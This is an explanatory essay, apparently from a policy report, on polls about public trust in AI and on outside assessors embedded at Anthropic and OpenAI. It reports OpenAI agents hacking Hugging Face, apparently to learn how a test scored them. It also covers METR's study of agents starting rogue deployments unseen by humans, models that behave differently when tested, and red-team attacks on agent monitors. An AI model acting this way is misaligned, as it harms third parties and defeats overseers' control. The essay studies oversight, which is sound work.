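Pew asked people in 25 countries in spring 2025 whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55% did, including 89% in India, 44% in the United States and 22% in Greece. India had no general AI law at the time, so Indians were probably expressing confidence in their government as a whole. In a late 2024 survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, 72% of people in Britain said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier.

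### Whether the failures changed people's minds

A visible failure in July 2026 does not seem to have destroyed Americans' trust in AI. In a Quinnipiac poll that March, 55% of 1,397 adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. When Quinnipiac asked the same question in September, 53% did. Given both polls' margins of error, the true change in that share was probably between a fall of 7 percentage points and a rise of 3. By comparison, approval of new nuclear plants was far lower after Three Mile Island than before it.

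The larger change came in the year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when the share expecting more harm than good rose 11 points from 44% in April 2025.

Answers to two Reuters/Ipsos questions also changed little. In October 2026, 62% of voters thought AI could get out of control and threaten humanity's future, roughly the same share as in August 2025. The share of adults who said AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points, so the rise could be due to chance.

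The Annenberg survey is a useful baseline because the same 1,241 people answered it twice, in February or March and again in June or July. The second round ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's announcement. The share who expected AI to be bad for the country barely changed, from 42% to 39%, but opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%. Opinion can therefore move quickly without news of an AI escaping its developer's control. In Quinnipiac's March poll, the most common reason for opposing a local data centre was the cost of electricity.

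None of these repeated questions measured trust in developers, and the polls that did each used different wording. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported that 82% of voters in August 2023 did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. In a 2025 Pew study, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By May 2026, 69% distrusted AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Văn Hóa's *Người Mỹ lo ngại về những tác động của Trí tuệ nhân tạo*. The questions differ too much for these figures, together with Quinnipiac's 74%, to show a steady rise since 2025.

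Trust may not have collapsed because most people had little left to lose. Slovic's asymmetry principle predicts how people who trust an operator will react to a failure, so it cannot be tested on people who never trusted the operator. The wish for caution is not new either. In the 2023 poll that Vox described, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down, and in 2025 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if that slowed progress, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*.

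Polls can also miss changes in how sure people are. Someone who thought in March that AI would probably do more harm than good, and was certain of it by September, would have given Quinnipiac the same answer both times.

Many people may also judge AI by its effect on jobs. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, and the share who expected it to do more harm than good rose from 44% to 55%. Two polls can't establish that one change caused the other, but someone who mainly fears losing her job has little reason to answer differently after an AI agent hacked a technology company.

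Party loyalty also matters. In the Annenberg survey, 80% of Democrats but only 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Pew reported in September 2026 that Democrats were "now" more worried than Republicans. The technology is the same for both parties, so some people may be reacting to a Republican president's enthusiasm for it. But most Republicans also want more regulation, so it is hard to attribute the public's general unease to dislike of President Trump.

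These explanations fit the evidence better than a collapse in trust does. But the failures of 2026 mostly harmed companies and government websites, and the public might react very differently if an AI system killed people.

### Using AI without trusting it

The share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026. Only 21% thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time, a share that Quinnipiac found had barely changed. Evidently, people started using AI without first deciding that it was reliable.

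It can be sensible to use AI without trusting it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe can see whether the answer looks right, and a mistake will only ruin a dinner. Other people use AI because their employer expects it. A person can also benefit from a technology she thinks is bad for everyone else. In the ABC News poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally.

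Heavy users of AI view it more favorably than non-users. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a positive effect on the country and 29% a negative one, while 9% of non-users expected a positive effect and 54% a negative one. Experience may have reassured the heavy users, or people who disliked AI may have avoided it. But 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of non-users, so developers can't treat heavy use as approval of the current rules.

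AI use is not rising steadily, either. Annenberg found that the share of people who had not used AI in the past month grew from 16% in the spring to 21% in the summer, before the disclosures began.

Some people cannot decide whether to accept AI because they do not know when it is used on them. In a June 2026 Pew survey of more than 3,400 adults, 46% did not know whether AI had ever played a part in their medical care, according to CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims*. More than half were open to AI analysing scans and test results under a professional's supervision, but 41% did not want it to make a diagnosis on its own.

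### What polls cannot show

Many people who answer questions about AI have not thought about it much. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 53% said they knew just some or hardly anything about it. But ignorance does not fully explain their worries. Half of those who said they knew a great deal were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Those who said they knew a great deal were also more likely to be excited (44% against 12%). Respondents rated their own knowledge, and some may have overrated it.

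Citizens' assemblies could show what people think after hearing the arguments. Rose wants governments and companies to use them and similar methods to learn the public's priorities.

Polls are usually vague about what people would have to give up for AI safety. Quinnipiac's question about independent standards mentioned slower development, but not how much slower or what people would have to do without. In Annenberg's poll, 57% of Americans said AI would help medical research. Some of them might become less cautious if they learned that a safety review would delay a treatment they needed by two years. Eighty-one percent told Quinnipiac that safety should come before innovation, while 69% thought it important to keep competing with China. People can easily support both goals when nobody asks how much of one they would sacrifice for the other.

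Polls, however accurate, measure only descriptive legitimacy, but they can help apply Beetham's test of whether shared beliefs justify the rules. If nearly nine in ten Americans think a powerful AI system needs an independent review before release, and federal law does not require one, the law falls short of the public's standard.

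## Whether independent assessors can check on the public's behalf

Most Americans want independent reviews of the most powerful AI systems. Since the autumn of 2026, a few outside assessors have been working inside two of the companies that build these systems. They can examine training records and unreleased models that citizens could not obtain or understand. Their work gives citizens grounds for trust only if the assessors would probably find a serious fault and could report it publicly.

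### Amodei's proposal

Support for placing assessors inside AI companies grew after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the idea in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. As a first step, he wanted each leading company to give a team of outsiders permanent, employee-like access. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the team would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and help assess alignment during training. He also thought this would make it easier for companies to set common standards, because outsiders could verify what each was doing.

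OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported.

Access to training helps assessors because a finished model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Assessors who can read the training records can look for signs that the developer accidentally rewarded deception, so they rely less on the model's behaviour during tests.

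### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities and behaviour in AI models, were working in its offices. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. They will study whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, whether models have tried to, and whether anyone would notice. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for misconduct that OpenAI's tests missed. ITPro reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

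The table compares the main terms. The Anthropic terms come from CNA and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The OpenAI terms come from Mowshowitz, Mother Jones and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. METR describes its funding in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
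|---|---|---|
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Depends on the assessor and the task; can include unreleased models, source code and training data |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with a colleague | Apollo may talk to staff OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
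| Choice of assessor | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose all four, and in many cases approves individual team members |
| Funding | METR takes no payment but gets free use of models | METR takes no payment here either |
| Redaction | Only in narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can publicly dispute a cut | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain how cuts affect its conclusions |
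| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports, but can use what staff tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

METR has the best terms Anthropic offers. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of a risk report, is in the lowest. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says assessors should not depend on it financially, but it is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for the first phase of another assessment.

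### Why the companies want limits

Anthropic and OpenAI worry that assessors could take secrets to a competitor. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, negotiators discussed having company employees watch the assessors and barring people from working inside two companies at once. Some of what assessors see could also help criminals. These fears are reasonable. METR has disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

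A detail that would help a competitor can also be evidence that a model is dangerous. Amodei had written that assessors should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Yet as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. The terms Anthropic announced ten days later were much closer to what Amodei had promised.

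Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a public authority and a bank cannot remove them, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

OpenAI defended itself differently in a statement to NPR, saying that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of assessment. It expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time and says they can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved.

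### What the critics object to

Several researchers think OpenAI has broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had dismissed, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly.

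The limits on conversations seem more serious to me than the lack of Slack.

Assessors might learn a lot from staff messages, but employees might write less candidly if they knew outsiders were reading them, as O'Neill warned. If a worried engineer approaches Apollo privately, Apollo may have to tell her employer before it can listen to her concerns. In Japan, TEPCO learned the name of an inspector after he reported its falsified records, and anyone who remembers such a case might keep quiet.

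Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI has too much say over what the assessors investigate. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed. But METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs criticizes Anthropic's arrangement. He says six people cannot audit a leading AI company because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. That is a good reason to doubt that they would find a fault nobody at Anthropic knows about. They could still discourage deliberate concealment, since managers cannot be sure which documents the six will read.

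David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among those who doubt that METR is independent of Anthropic, because both have ties to the AI safety movement. But METR has publicly criticised Anthropic. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that this section of the company's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. An assessor that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published this. Still, even honest assessors who share a developer's outlook may overlook the same dangers as the developer.

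### What METR has been able to find out

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how much an assessor can learn that citizens cannot. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR then examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

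METR considered whether the agents could start rogue deployments, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months. No outsider could have reached that conclusion by using the companies' public products.

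METR also disclosed weaknesses in the exercise. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could have withdrawn without the public knowing. Companies could remove such information from the report, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the removal was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the main question. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, partly because it depends on good relations with them.

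These admissions make METR more believable, but they are also reasons not to treat the report as an audit. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that assessors know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months without taking payment from developers for its assessments, so money may be less of a problem for it than access.

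The companies had no right to approve the joint report, but when METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post.

Assessors can also examine material that a developer withholds from the public. In 2025 METR read the full version of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, interviewed key employees, and judged that the cuts in the public version were on balance justified. Readers still had to trust METR, but they no longer had to rely on Anthropic's word alone that the missing passages didn't weaken its argument.

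### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, investigated. They reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently in large part to learn how the test scored them. Hugging Face could study the damage to its own systems, but it could not have read the agents' reasoning without OpenAI's help.

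OpenAI planned a two-day visit, which grew to six days over three visits. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the third visit, after they pointed out gaps. Someone less familiar with such records might not have noticed the gaps.

The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses often missed key details or were wrong. The investigators could therefore establish much of what happened, but were less able to rule out something that nobody had thought to look for.

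OpenAI removed private information from the report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from the company. They said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they said they had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders after an accident, and that this had affected how they wrote and edited the report.

### What an approval is worth

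Suppose 1,000 AI systems need assessment and 100 of them are unsafe. An assessor approves 95% of the safe systems and 20% of the unsafe ones, so 855 safe systems and 20 unsafe ones pass. The chance that an approved system is unsafe is

20 ÷ (20 + 855) ≈ 0.023

The approval has lowered the chance that the system is unsafe from 10% to about 2.3%. If the assessor is less thorough and approves 80% of unsafe systems, the chance falls only to about 8.6%. Both assessors approve most of the systems they see, so a citizen could not easily tell from their approval rates which is more thorough.

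A second approval can help a lot if the assessors make their mistakes independently. Another assessor as good as the better one would approve only 4 of the 20 unsafe systems she approved, along with about 812 of the safe ones. The chance that a system with both approvals is unsafe would then be about 0.5%. If he has the same blind spots and approves everything she does, the chance stays at 2.3%. If he approves 12 of the 20 unsafe systems, it falls to about 1.5%.

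OpenAI's four assessors will mostly examine different things, so their reports would cover more of the company's work than four independent assessments of the same question. But the assessors would be less likely to catch each other's mistakes, because a fault that METR missed might lie outside Apollo's task.

An approval is weaker evidence of safety when the developer can choose which assessment to publish. If a developer secretly consulted three independent assessors of the better kind and needed only one to approve, about 49% of unsafe systems would get an approval, compared with 20% under a single assessor. Citizens who saw that approval and knew about the practice should put the chance that the system is unsafe at about 5%.

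A developer's veto over publication has a different effect. If an honest assessor examines a system and the developer blocks publication of every refusal, a published approval is still as good evidence of safety as before, but the public loses the warning that a refusal would give. In the example, 80 unsafe systems and 45 safe ones would fail, so a system that fails has a 64% chance of being unsafe. Citizens who know that the assessment took place could draw that conclusion from the developer's silence. Developers should therefore have to announce each assessment when it begins, even if they may keep some of its contents secret.

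Assessors usually describe risks instead of approving or rejecting a system, and nobody knows what share of misaligned systems they would approve. METR, one such assessor, has some evidence that it finds problems developers miss. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents, and a joint team from METR and Redwood later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses but did not show how many remained.

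Two teams working separately on the same system could roughly estimate how many faults it has. If one team found 10 faults, the other found 8, and 4 were the same, then the second team found 40% of the first team's faults. If its 8 faults were also 40% of the total, there would be 20 faults, including 6 that neither team had found. The true number would probably be higher, because some faults are harder to find than others and both teams would tend to miss those.

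### Auditors in Gujarat

Changing how assessors are chosen and paid can make them more honest, according to an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to have private auditors measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to compare this system with a new one across 473 factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

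They randomly assigned about half the factories to the new system. Each of these factories got a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements to check them, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements found that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard. Auditing firms that worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, so the rules, rather than better auditors, produced much of the improvement. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters.

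The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment alone would have achieved, but it does show that an auditor's honesty can depend strongly on who pays the auditor and who checks the audits. Under a similar system for AI, developers could pay a levy and a public body could assign the assessors. Anthropic has said that the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for this work.

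Two parts of the Gujarat system would be hard to copy. The state had many auditing firms, whereas very few organisations can assess a leading AI model, and some of those already work closely with the developers. Technicians could return to a chimney and measure it again, but nobody can measure a model's alignment that way. The public body could instead test assessors on models in which researchers had hidden faults, and stop assigning work to those who rarely found them.

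### What the law adds

California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety policies and a report on each new frontier model. According to Lawfare, it exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Developers must disclose how far outside assessors were involved in evaluating a model, but they don't have to involve any. An earlier draft would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision.

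According to The Decoder, Anthropic supported another transparency measure, Illinois's SB 315. Amodei has since argued that such measures are no longer enough. He wants mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and a government agency that can block dangerous models, and compares this to how the American aviation regulator inspects aircraft. The Boeing 737 MAX shows that such a regulator can leave too much of the work to the manufacturer.

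Two California bills from 2025 proposed state oversight of AI assessors. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, rules on conflicts of interest and a way for the public to report misconduct. These measures would help citizens find out who an auditor was and whether anyone had complained, but a registered auditor could still be bad at detecting misalignment. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI systems, and an early version would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits. This protection would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier unless the state assigned one.

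In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for further laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz describes these principles as a minimum and says that Amodei opposes a broad federal ban on stricter state rules.

Legislation could give assessors a right to keep their access even when a developer wants them to leave, which no voluntary agreement can do. If Anthropic ended METR's access next year, METR could say so, but it could not report what it would have found. A legal right of access would also let METR publish an unflattering finding without worrying that the next developer would refuse to let it in.
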